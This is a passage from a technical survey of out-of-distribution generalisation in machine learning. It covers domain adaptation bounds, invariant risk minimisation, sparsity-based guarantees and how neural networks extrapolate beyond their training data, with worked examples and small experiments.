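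Engineers have nevertheless tried to make the discrepancy small through domain-adversarial training. A network learns to represent images in such a way that a second classifier cannot tell training images from test images. This lowers two terms of the bound, but Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out that it can raise $\lambda$ by an arbitrary amount. Suppose that half the training images but only a tenth of the test images show dogs, and the rest show cats. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in both sets, any classifier that uses it answers "dog" equally often in both. A classifier with no errors in training gives that answer half the time, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the test images. Even if the proportions matched, the method could fail, because the network could represent test cats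 the way it represents training dogs, and test dogs the way it represents training cats. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which the training objective is at its minimum but the test error is arbitrarily bad.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm that receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$ is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, assuming only a small discrepancy or only a small joint error.

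The photographs show why a small joint error is not enough. Let $H$ contain rules A and B, and let every training image have a red pixel and every test image a yellow one. Suppose rule A labels every image correctly in one world and rule B does in another. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, and in both $\lambda = 0$. The algorithm receives the same data in both, so it returns the same function. Each of that function's answers on the test images is wrong in exactly one world, so its two test error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more.

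Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give an example with a small discrepancy but a large joint error, using 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0. The training distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test distribution is uniform over the even-numbered points, all with label 1. $H$ contains the threshold rules that assign label 1 below some value $t$ and label 0 from $t$ upwards. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so half the discrepancy is at most 1/500. But a rule that fits the training data assigns label 0 from point 1 onwards, so it is wrong on at least 499 of the 500 test points. The joint error is 0.998. Covariate shift holds only because no point occurs in both distributions, but the outcome would not change much if every missing point were given a tiny probability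 so that the supports coincided. Again, the algorithm cannot distinguish this case from one in which the even-numbered points also have label 0.

Reweighting does not solve the problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other. A similar example uses threshold rules. Suppose 900 training points lie in the lower half of the line, with label 0, and 100 lie in the upper half, with label 1. The best threshold rule answers 0 everywhere. If the test points lie among the 100 upper points, reweighting gives those 100 the most weight, and the best rule now answers 1 in the upper half. This helps if the test points have label 1 and does great harm if they have label 0, but the training data are the same in both cases.

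These theorems cover only algorithms that receive no labelled test cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse learners that give weight $\alpha$ to errors on a small labelled sample from $Q$ and weight $1-\alpha$ to errors on a large sample from $P$. The expected value of this weighted error differs from the true test error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda)$, where $d$ is the discrepancy and $\lambda$ is the joint error. If $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$ is 60 percentage points, for example, setting $\alpha = 0.8$ reduces the bound to 12 points. However, a larger $\alpha$ also makes the estimate noisier, because it depends more on the small sample.

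### Learning from several environments

Variation within the training data is another source of information. A developer may have records from several hospitals, or photographs from several cameras, and know which hospital or camera each example came from. Some relations between features and labels will be the same in all these environments, and one can hope they will also hold in a new environment.

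Arjovsky and others turned this idea into a training objective in 2019 and called it invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Suppose a model must tell two handwritten digits apart by shape and colour. Shape indicates the right digit 75% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, relies mainly on colour, so the model will do badly if the relation between colour and digit is reversed when the model is used. But the best weight for colour differs between the training environments. If the two features are independent given the digit, colour should contribute log-odds of 2.2 in one environment and 1.4 in the other, while shape should contribute 1.1 in both. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that a single classifier $\beta$ on top of it is optimal in every environment,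 which excludes colour.

Since the exact requirement is hard to impose, the practical version adds a penalty. With $R_e$ for the expected loss in environment $e$, $E$ for the number of environments and $c$ for the strength of the penalty, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi,\beta) + c\,\big\|\nabla_\beta R_e(\Phi,\beta)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient is zero when no small change to $\beta$ would reduce the loss in environment $e$.

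Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested the reasoning in a model simple enough to solve. Each example has invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose averages for each label differ between environments. The features are normally distributed, and the learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments. If the inputs are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM requirement and has a lower loss than the right one.

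A small example shows how this happens. Suppose all features have standard deviation 1 and the two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, are equally common. For label $+1$, the one invariant feature averages 1, and two environmental features average $(2,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. For label $-1$, the signs are reversed. Each environmental feature varies between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both, so IRM treats the sum as invariant. The invariant feature alone gives 84% accuracy. Adding the sum raises this to 99%, so IRM selects the predictor that uses both. In a new environment where the environmental features average $(-2,-1)$ for label $+1$, that predictor is only 7% accurate. A third training environment with averages $(1,1)$ would have shown that the sum is not invariant. In general, each environment rules out one more combination, so 100 environmental features require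 101 environments, and few datasets have that many.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the averages of the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, the probability that a training input falls outside the regions near those averages can be about $10^{-54}$, so what the predictor does there has a negligible effect on the penalty and no realistic dataset would reveal it. In a test environment whose averages are far enough from those seen in training, nearly all inputs fall outside these regions. If the environmental relations are also reversed strongly enough, the error exceeds roughly 97%. Like the construction in the previous section, this one changes a function where the training distribution has almost no probability. It shows that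 the IRM objective does not exclude such predictors, though not that training would find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that enough environments to cover the possibilities would guarantee success, but ordinary training should then do just as well.

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* gives another argument for ordinary training. It models domain generalization as a game in which an adversary chooses new test distributions by reweighting the training groups, and proves that ordinary training, possibly with added noise, achieves the best possible worst-case result. In most benchmarks, invariance methods have also shown little advantage over ordinary training. But the proof does not show that ordinary training extrapolates well, because the best possible worst-case result may still be poor.

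What the learner needs is a premise about how invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state one explicitly. They define a feature's variation as the largest distance between its distributions in any two environments, comparing only cases with the same label. A feature is informative if its distributions for different labels stay well apart in every environment. The premise is that there is an increasing function $s$, with $s(v)$ approaching 0 as $v$ does, such that every sufficiently informative feature satisfies

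$$V_{\text{all}} \;\le\; s(V_{\text{train}}),$$

where $V_{\text{train}}$ is its variation across the training environments and $V_{\text{all}}$ its variation across all environments, including unseen ones. They call $s$ the expansion function. For a network with a linear final layer, the worst loss over all environments then exceeds the worst training loss by at most a constant times $s$ of the network's own variation. A matching lower bound shows that for some problems one cannot do better than this, up to a constant.

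Some problems have no expansion function. If every training environment shows one digit on red and the other on blue, and the colours are swapped elsewhere, then background colour has zero variation in training but large variation overall. Since $s(0) = 0$, no expansion function can account for that increase, so the premise is false. The red pixel is a similar case because it also never varies in training.

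Ye and colleagues plotted nearly two million features of networks trained on real data from Office-Home, a benchmark of object images in several styles. No expansion function fitted all of them, because some uninformative features were stable in the training styles and unstable elsewhere. Once they removed features below a threshold of informativeness (0.15 on their scale), they found a function that fitted the rest. This is encouraging, but they needed data from styles that the networks had not seen to find it. A developer who has only the training environments does not know the expansion function $s$, and Ye and colleagues treat it as unknown when they use the theory to choose between models.

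### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues use neither a distance over the whole class nor several environments. They begin with the weight ratio, the lowest ratio of training to test probability over all events $B$ that matter in the test distribution:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) \;=\; \inf_{B:\;\Pr_Q[B]\ge\varepsilon}\;\frac{\Pr_P[B]}{\Pr_Q[B]}.$$

If a function is wrong on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of test cases, it is wrong on at least a share $\varepsilon\rho$ of training cases. The VC theorem therefore still holds if one replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\rho$ in the required number of examples. For the day and night photographs, $\rho$ is $0.01/0.50 = 0.02$ for small $\varepsilon$, so a developer needs somewhat more than fifty times as many examples. Only events with test probability of at least $\varepsilon$ count towards $\rho$, so if the only change is that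 0.1% of test images are of an entirely new kind, $\rho$ is still about 0.9 at $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

With the red pixel, however, $\rho = 0$. To deal with such cases they assume that each input consists of $n$ separate features and that the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that it depends on at most $k$ of them. The learner also considers only $k$-sparse rules. Write $\mathrm{Feat}(h)$ for the features that a rule $h$ depends on, and let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of rules on any fixed set of $k$ features. Then for some constant $C$, if

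$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits the $m$ training examples has error at most $\varepsilon$ on every test distribution that agrees with $P$ on the features in $A = \mathrm{Feat}(h)\cup\mathrm{Feat}(f)$. On all other features the test distribution can be completely different, even to the point of sharing no inputs with $P$.

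The proof first shows that $h$ is wrong equally often in training and test. This holds because whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$, which have the same joint distribution in both. The ordinary VC theorem then bounds the error on $P$. The class of $k$-sparse rules is a union of at most $n^k$ smaller classes, one for each choice of features, and its VC dimension is at most $4d + 10k\ln n$.

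The $k\log n$ term arises because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter. With $n = 10{,}000$ features and $k = 5$, there are about $8 \times 10^{17}$ possible sets of five, but $k\ln n$ is only about 46. Doubling the number of features adds about 3.5 to it. By comparison, a linear rule that uses all the features has VC dimension 10,000.

The theorem still holds without exact agreement on $A$, with $r\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, if the weight ratio on those features is at least $r$. But agreement on the true rule's features alone is not enough. The true rule uses only the animal, and the distribution of animals can stay the same when the pixel turns yellow. Rule B fits the training images but fails after this change because $\mathrm{Feat}(h)$ includes the pixel.

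Aaronson and colleagues base their answer to Goodman's riddle on this result. Let the features be the time $t$ and whether the object is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends on one feature, while the grue hypothesis depends on both. A learner restricted to 1-sparse rules can only choose the green hypothesis, and the theorem guarantees that this hypothesis will hold at later times if the true rule is also 1-sparse. The answer depends on which features count as basic.

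Aaronson and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. The first layer of a neural network mixes its inputs linearly, so a rule that depends on only a few coordinates in one coordinate system may depend on all the coordinates in another. They therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which are rules of the form $g(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ reduces the $n$ inputs to $k$ weighted sums. $A$ is then the subspace spanned by the weighted sums that $h$ and $f$ use, and $P$ and $Q$ need to agree only on the projection of the inputs onto $A$.

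This extension requires more careful restrictions on $g$, because a single square-wave function applied to a freely chosen weighted sum can produce every labelling of arbitrarily many points. It also increases the VC dimension. For functions built from polynomial thresholds, a family that includes many neural networks, the VC dimension is finite but contains a term proportional to $kn$. In the example where $k\ln n$ was 46, $kn$ is 50,000. Aaronson and colleagues show that growth in proportion to $n$ is unavoidable.

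The other drawback is that the answer to Goodman becomes weaker. If $x$ stands for the animal and $y$ for the pixel, each 0 or 1, rule B answers "dog" exactly when $x + y = 1$, so it depends on one weighted sum, just as rule A does. Unless $g$ has to be something like a single threshold, the version that works in any linearly mixed coordinates no longer favours rule A. That version also still takes $x$ and $y$ as given, because only linear changes of coordinates leave it unaffected, and replacing $x$ with $x \oplus y$ is not linear.

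The final theorem drops the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error on $P$ that any rule in the class achieves, let $\lambda$ be the joint error as before, and let $r$ be a lower bound on the weight ratio on the relevant features. With enough examples, the rule with the lowest training error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \varepsilon.$$

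If $\mathrm{opt}$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 12%, the bound is 17% plus $\varepsilon$ when the distributions agree on the relevant features, and 34% plus $\varepsilon$ when $r = 0.5$. The relevant features are those of $h$ and of the rule with the lowest joint error. The bound no longer includes the discrepancy, but it still includes $\lambda$, and estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the test distribution.

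### From California to Texas

In an appendix, Aaronson and colleagues tested on real data whether sparser models transfer better. They used 2024 records from the American Community Survey to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000, training on 81,451 Californians and testing on 58,797 Texans. They expanded the records into 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features usually used for this task. They fitted logistic regression, a linear method, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and varied the penalty to get models that used between 8 and about 700 columns. The accuracies below are averages over five runs and give equal weight to the two income groups.

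| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy in California hardly changed, but accuracy in Texas fell by more than nine points. Someone choosing a model by its held-out score would not have seen this drop. At about 100 columns, the models also began to use features whose frequencies differed more between the two states.

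The experiment supports the general idea more than it supports the theorem. The sparsest model was not the most accurate in Texas, where going from 8 to 102 columns raised accuracy by five points. Some of the collapse may also come from how the data were coded, since any column for a category found only in California is zero for every Texan. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They did not know which features the true rule uses, and they compared the states one feature at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all the relevant features.

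### The features of the true rule

That last gap also arises outside the experiment. A user can inspect a model and list the features it depends on, but the theorem also requires agreement on $\mathrm{Feat}(f)$, the features of the true rule. As Aaronson and colleagues note, the guarantee holds even if the learner does not know $\mathrm{Feat}(f)$, but a user must know it, or at least know that none of its features has changed, to tell whether the guarantee covers a particular test distribution.

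Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict bleeding after surgery from age and blood pressure, and every patient in its records had stopped taking aspirin beforehand. A second hospital, where half the patients keep taking aspirin, adopts the model. If aspirin affects bleeding, then it belongs to $\mathrm{Feat}(f)$, its distribution has changed, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If aspirin has no effect, the guarantee holds. The first hospital's records could be identical in both cases, because aspirin never varied in them, so collecting more of them would not show whether aspirin affects bleeding.

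A cautious user could impose a stronger condition than the theorem's and require the two distributions to agree on the model's features together with *every* possible set of $k$ others. In principle, unlabelled test inputs would be enough to check this. But the condition would fail if a single pixel changed, even an irrelevant one, which is also the main weakness of the discrepancy bound. The sparsity theorem avoids that weakness only by assuming that some changes do not matter.

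Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proposed that assumptions of this sort should be precise, strong enough to prove something, and understandable to an expert in the field, who could then judge whether they hold in a given case. They thought few of the assumptions in use met all these requirements. Sparsity does fairly well when the features have familiar meanings. A photographer knows that the colour of a corner pixel has nothing to do with whether an animal is a cat, and a surgeon knows to ask about aspirin. Both draw on causal knowledge from outside the training data, which statisticians can state formally. When the features are 10,000 quantities computed inside a neural network, it is much less clear who could judge whether the assumption holds.

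## Theorems and tests of how a fitted function behaves outside its data

A bound that covers a whole hypothesis class has to allow for functions that training would never produce. Several groups have instead studied what a network trained by gradient descent predicts far from its training data, and for which target functions those predictions are correct.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The simplest case is a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on its input if that is positive and gives zero otherwise, so the network computes

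$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i x + b_i).$$

Each unit is off on one side of the point $-b_i/w_i$ and grows linearly on the other side. The graph of $f$ therefore consists of straight pieces that meet at these points. To the right of the last one, no unit switches on or off again. The units with positive $w_i$ are on, the others are off, and

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_{w_i>0} a_i w_i\Big)x + \text{constant}.$$

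The same happens along any straight line through a space of many inputs, because the input to each unit changes linearly along the line. Deeper ReLU networks also have only finitely many linear pieces.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fitting $x^2$ on $[-3,3]$. The curve has slope 6 at $x=3$, so a ReLU network continues it as roughly the line $6x-9$. The line gives 27 instead of 36 at $x=6$, and 171 instead of 900 at $x=30$.

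The argument above shows only that the network eventually becomes straight, and the last bend could lie a long way out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks. Along any ray from the origin, the network's slope comes within $\varepsilon$ of a fixed value at a distance proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitesimal steps, which makes the network equivalent to the linearised one in the section on in-distribution theory. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions were almost straight just outside the training range, and linear regressions on them always had an $R^2$ above 0.99 (1 is a perfect line). These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

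However, Xu and colleagues proved that the same kind of network converges to a linear target everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin, with some in every direction. In $d$ dimensions, $2d$ well-chosen examples are enough. When the researchers held one input constant in training, or allowed only negative values for some inputs, the error outside the data was much larger. The red pixel is an example, because an input that never varies leaves most directions uncovered.

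Networks with activation functions other than ReLU extrapolate differently. In the fits of $x^2$ by Rocha and colleagues, a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off on both sides, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other. A GELU network fitted to $x^2$ normally contains units facing in both directions, so the network as a whole is nearly linear on both sides. In a network of 64 units, 34 faced right and 30 left, and the tails had slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. At $x=200$ the network predicted about 1,100, where the target is 40,000.

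A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the target is piecewise linear. For example, a network trained on $|x|$ with data on both sides of zero learns the function and extrapolates with almost no error. But Rocha and colleagues point out that the data must contain every bend. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not reproduce the other 47, though some setting of its parameters would reproduce all fifty.

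### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that image classifiers' predictions instead tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, it consists of the class frequencies in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show dogs, the predicted probability of "dog" tends towards 70% for unfamiliar pictures.

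They measured each shift by how well a simple model could distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. Across eight datasets of images and text and three loss functions, predictions were closer to the constant when the shift was larger. Their explanation is that training leaves each layer's weights responsive to only a few directions in the space of features, and unfamiliar inputs produce features that lie mostly outside these directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants added in each layer. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced roughly the optimal constant.

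Their theorem supports the first part for deep ReLU networks without biases. It shows that the output stays large only if the features of strange inputs lie close to one particular direction in each layer. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that strange inputs usually miss this direction, but they report exceptions. Inputs designed to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the pictures were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise, perhaps because it mistook uneven texture for wrinkles.

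Rocha and colleagues suggest that networks diverge when their output is unbounded and they lack normalisation layers, which keep the size of the features in check. Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks without normalisation, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The kind of shift also differs. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards along a ray, while noise, rotation and changes in drawing style alter the pattern in an image but leave the pixel values in roughly their usual range.

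Linear growth and drift towards a constant can both occur in the same small network. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,x_1) - \max(0,-x_1)$, which equals $x_1$, and let the training inputs lie near $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The input $(0.1,\,0.995)$ has about the same length as these but points in a new direction, and the output shrinks to 0.1. The input $(10,\,99.5)$ points in the same new direction but is a hundred times longer, and the output is 10. Neither behaviour depends on the correct answers outside the training data. It is therefore natural to expect linear growth when a regression uses a few quantities that leave their old range, and drift towards a constant when images or text are of an unfamiliar kind.

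### Two feature maps for a sine curve

A developer can change the continuation without changing the fit. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks, each with five hidden layers, on noise-free values of $\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. One received $x$ itself. The other received the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Such a transformation of the input before it reaches the model is called a feature map. They then tested both networks on $[\pi, 3\pi]$, and scored the predictions against two possible truths, the sine and its degree-nine Taylor polynomial,

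$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

The polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine on the training interval, but at $3\pi$, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 796. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of the target's average size, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 100%.

| Input to the network | Error on $[-\pi,\pi]$ | Error on $[\pi,3\pi]$ if the truth is the sine | Error on $[\pi,3\pi]$ if the truth is the polynomial |
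|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| $(\sin x, \cos x)$ | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The second network succeeds because the inputs $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ have the same sine and cosine, so the network must give them the same output. Every test point coincides with a point on the circle that the training data already covered. The feature map therefore turns extrapolation into interpolation, which works only if the target repeats every $2\pi$. If the target is the polynomial, it does not repeat and the network fails.

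A pretrained model can get such an assumption from its earlier training or from its user. Aguilar and colleagues tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, on the sine. With the same weights, its error was 226.2% when they gave it $x$ and 0.1% when they gave it the sine and cosine. TimesFM, which forecasts time series, had an error of 8.9% on the sine without such help. But when they gave it values of the polynomial, it still continued them as something like a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

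A model can extrapolate badly even with a suitable feature map. In a second experiment the candidate functions were $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$, which agree at $x=1$ and $x=2$ and differ little in between, but at $x=10$ equal 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns $x^2$ into a straight line. From noisy data on $[1,2]$, linear regression on the logarithms extrapolated $x^2$ up to $x=10$ with an error of 3.2%, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. Unlike the circle, the logarithm leaves the test inputs outside the training range, so the model still has to continue the line beyond its data, as linear regression always does.

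### When no test on the training interval can decide

Aguilar and colleagues also proved a limit on choosing between such candidates from the data. Suppose two functions have a root-mean-square difference of $\varepsilon$ over the training distribution. Someone draws $n$ examples labelled by one of the functions, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and has to decide which function it was. For any decision procedure, the probability of being right is at most

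$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

for at least one of the two functions, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Comparing scores on held-out data from the same interval is one such procedure.

For the sine and the degree-nine polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0015. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the bound is about 59%, little better than a coin toss. With a million examples, one could tell these two curves apart almost perfectly. But the degree-15 Taylor polynomial is about 10,000 times closer to the sine on the interval, so even a million examples would not be enough to tell that pair apart, and at $3\pi$ the polynomial differs from the sine by about 81. However much noisy data one has from the interval, there is some rival curve that the data cannot rule out. Noiseless data, as in the sine experiment,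 could in principle exclude any particular rival, but a network that fits the data only to within 0.3% does not use that precision.

Data from just outside the interval are much more informative. At $x=4$, less than one unit beyond $\pi$, the sine and the degree-nine polynomial differ by about 0.095. A companion result in the same work implies that twenty noisy readings there would identify the right curve 98% of the time. Aguilar and colleagues therefore recommend using cases near the boundary to choose between models. This rules out models that diverge from the right curve soon after the boundary, but not those that diverge later.

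### Functions with convergent power series

One can also exclude the rivals by assumption. A holomorphic function has a convergent power series around every point of its domain, including points with complex coordinates. Its values on any interval determine it wherever it can be extended, so in principle it can be extrapolated exactly, though small errors in the data can grow very quickly beyond the interval.

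Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, worked out how far one can go without this instability. The training inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ in each variable, and the test inputs may have any distribution on $[-\omega,\omega]$ in each variable, with $\omega > 1$. The assumption about the target has two parts: a number $b_i$ for each variable, which is smaller the more smoothly the target depends on that variable, and a budget $\varepsilon$ for how far the target extends into the complex numbers. Let $\zeta = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1}$. If the $b_i$ decrease fast enough and, for some $p$ between 0 and 1,

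$$\big(\zeta^{\,2/p-1} - 1\big)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon,$$

then with high probability the largest error anywhere in the test region is at most a constant times $(m/\log^4 m)^{1-1/p}$ for $m$ noise-free examples. Earlier bounds added a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, which stays the same however many examples one collects. Here the error goes to zero.

Reach trades off against speed. If the budget is seven times the sum of the $b_i$, the condition gives the following limits.

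| $p$ | Test inputs must stay within | Error shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1.25 | $(m/\log^4 m)^{-1}$ |
| 0.67 | ±1.59 | $(m/\log^4 m)^{-0.5}$ |
| 0.8 | ±2.13 | $(m/\log^4 m)^{-0.25}$ |

The limits can differ between variables. If the $b_i$ decrease quickly, so that later variables matter less and less, the permitted range of those variables can grow without bound. Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality.

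The theorem covers polynomials and a specially constructed family of neural networks. It assumes that the fit finds the function in the family with the smallest training error, which ordinary gradient descent may not do. The logarithms also matter, because with a million examples and natural logarithms, $m/\log^4 m$ is only about 27. Errors in the labels add a term proportional to $\|e\|_2/\log^2 m$, where $\|e\|_2$ is the length of the error vector. If each label is off by a similar amount, this term grows with the number of examples, so the theorem suits the nearly exact output of a simulator better than noisy measurements.

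In their experiments, an ordinary network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and another kind of network learned to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error on strongly shifted inputs fell steadily as training data increased, though more slowly than the error on the training distribution. This agrees with the theorem's prediction, but neither experiment can show that a new target satisfies the theorem's conditions.

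### Unseen combinations of familiar values

In many practical cases, each input stays within its training range and only the combination is new. Suppose a model predicts monthly rents from data in which small flats on the outskirts rent for \$500, large ones on the outskirts for \$800 and small ones in the centre for \$900, with no large flats in the centre. If size and location each add a fixed amount to the rent, a large central flat should rent for $800 + 900 - 500 = 1{,}200$ dollars.

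Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, turn this reasoning into a theorem about models of the form $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where each $f_i$ can be any function of its own feature or group of features. Such models extrapolate if each feature's own distribution stays nearly the same and the covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned, which means roughly that no feature is nearly determined by the others. The joint distribution can change a great deal, even to combinations of features that never occurred in training.

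A version for two features shows why. Suppose the true function is also additive, and write the model's error as $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, where both terms average zero. Let $\rho$ be the strongest correlation in training between any function of $x_1$ and any function of $x_2$. The mean squared error in training is at least $(1-\rho)$ times $\mathbb{E}[g_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[g_2^2]$. If each feature keeps its own distribution at test time, this sum stays the same, and the test error is at most twice the sum. The test error is therefore at most $2/(1-\rho)$ times the training error. If the three kinds of flat are equally common, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the factor is 4. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is 20, and at $\rho = 1$ there is no bound, because the data no longer separate the two effects.

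The guarantee concerns the average error over a new distribution. Predicting at a point beyond the range of the training data is a different problem, as *Engression* (2023) points out. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a related result for sums of two functions. If the first comes from a simpler class than the second, the test error is less sensitive to a shift in the joint distribution than to a shift in the second function's input alone.

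The weak point is the assumption that location adds a fixed amount to the rent. The three known rents fit equally well if location multiplies the rent instead, in which case a large central flat costs \$1,440.

### A preference for products of few inputs

Networks may extrapolate additively even when they are not constrained to. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied functions whose inputs are each $+1$ or $-1$. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. When some combinations of inputs are missing from the training data, many functions fit the rest. Of these, the lowest-degree interpolator puts the least weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on.

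In this notation, the target $x_0x_1$ is exclusive or. If the combination $(-1,-1)$ is left out of the training data, the function $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ fits the other three combinations without using a product of inputs. It gives $-3$ on the missing combination, where the correct answer is $+1$. The calculation is the same as the one for the rents, but this target is not additive.

Abbe and colleagues studied random features models, which are networks in which only the last layer is trained. They proved that such a model approaches the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data exactly when the network is very wide, the number of inputs $d$ is large and the target depends on only a few of them. To give a product of $k$ inputs a substantial coefficient, the squared length of the trained weight vector must grow at least in proportion to $d^k$. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest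 weight vector that fits the data, so it avoids high degrees. The theorem assumes that the activation function meets a technical condition. With $x^2$ as the activation, the preference for degree 1 over degree 2 disappears, and with ReLU it is weaker.

They also trained a transformer, the architecture used in language models, on every permitted combination of 15 inputs. For the exclusive-or target it learned almost exactly $x_0 + x_1 - 1$. Another target was

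$$x_0x_1 - 1.25\,x_1x_2 + 1.5\,x_2x_0,$$

with only those inputs in training for which $x_0x_1x_2 = 1$. On these, $x_0x_1$ equals $x_2$, and so on for the other pairs, so the function $x_2 - 1.25\,x_0 + 1.5\,x_1$ fits perfectly, and the transformer learned something very close to it. On all the unseen inputs $x_0x_1$ equals $-x_2$ instead. The learned function therefore has the right size and the wrong sign on every one of them.

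For the photographs with red pixels, a preference for low degrees, like the preference for few features, selects rule A only if the animal and the pixel are the basic inputs. The preference for low degrees is also not universal, since Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates and some other architectures leave more weight on high-degree products.

### Inputs longer than any in training

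Length generalisation means success on problems longer than those in training, such as adding ten-digit numbers after practice with five-digit ones. A standard test is parity, the product of all the inputs. Abbe and colleagues treat $+1$ as a blank, so that the length of a problem is the number of $-1$s in it. If a parity involves $k$ inputs and training contains only cases with at most $r$ of them equal to $-1$, the mean squared error of the lowest-degree interpolator over all inputs exceeds

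$$\binom{k-1}{r}^2.$$

For $k=15$ and $r=10$ this is about a million, whereas always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of 1. An ordinary multilayer network trained on parities of 15 inputs behaved in the predicted direction. With shorter training problems, it gave a smaller coefficient to the full product and larger coefficients to low-degree products.

The same reasoning applies when longer problems bring in new inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a lowest-degree interpolator fitted to short problems ignores every input that appears only in longer ones. If it used such an input, replacing that input with the constant 1, its value throughout training, would give a lower-degree function that fits equally well. The interpolator therefore fails on any target that depends on the new inputs.

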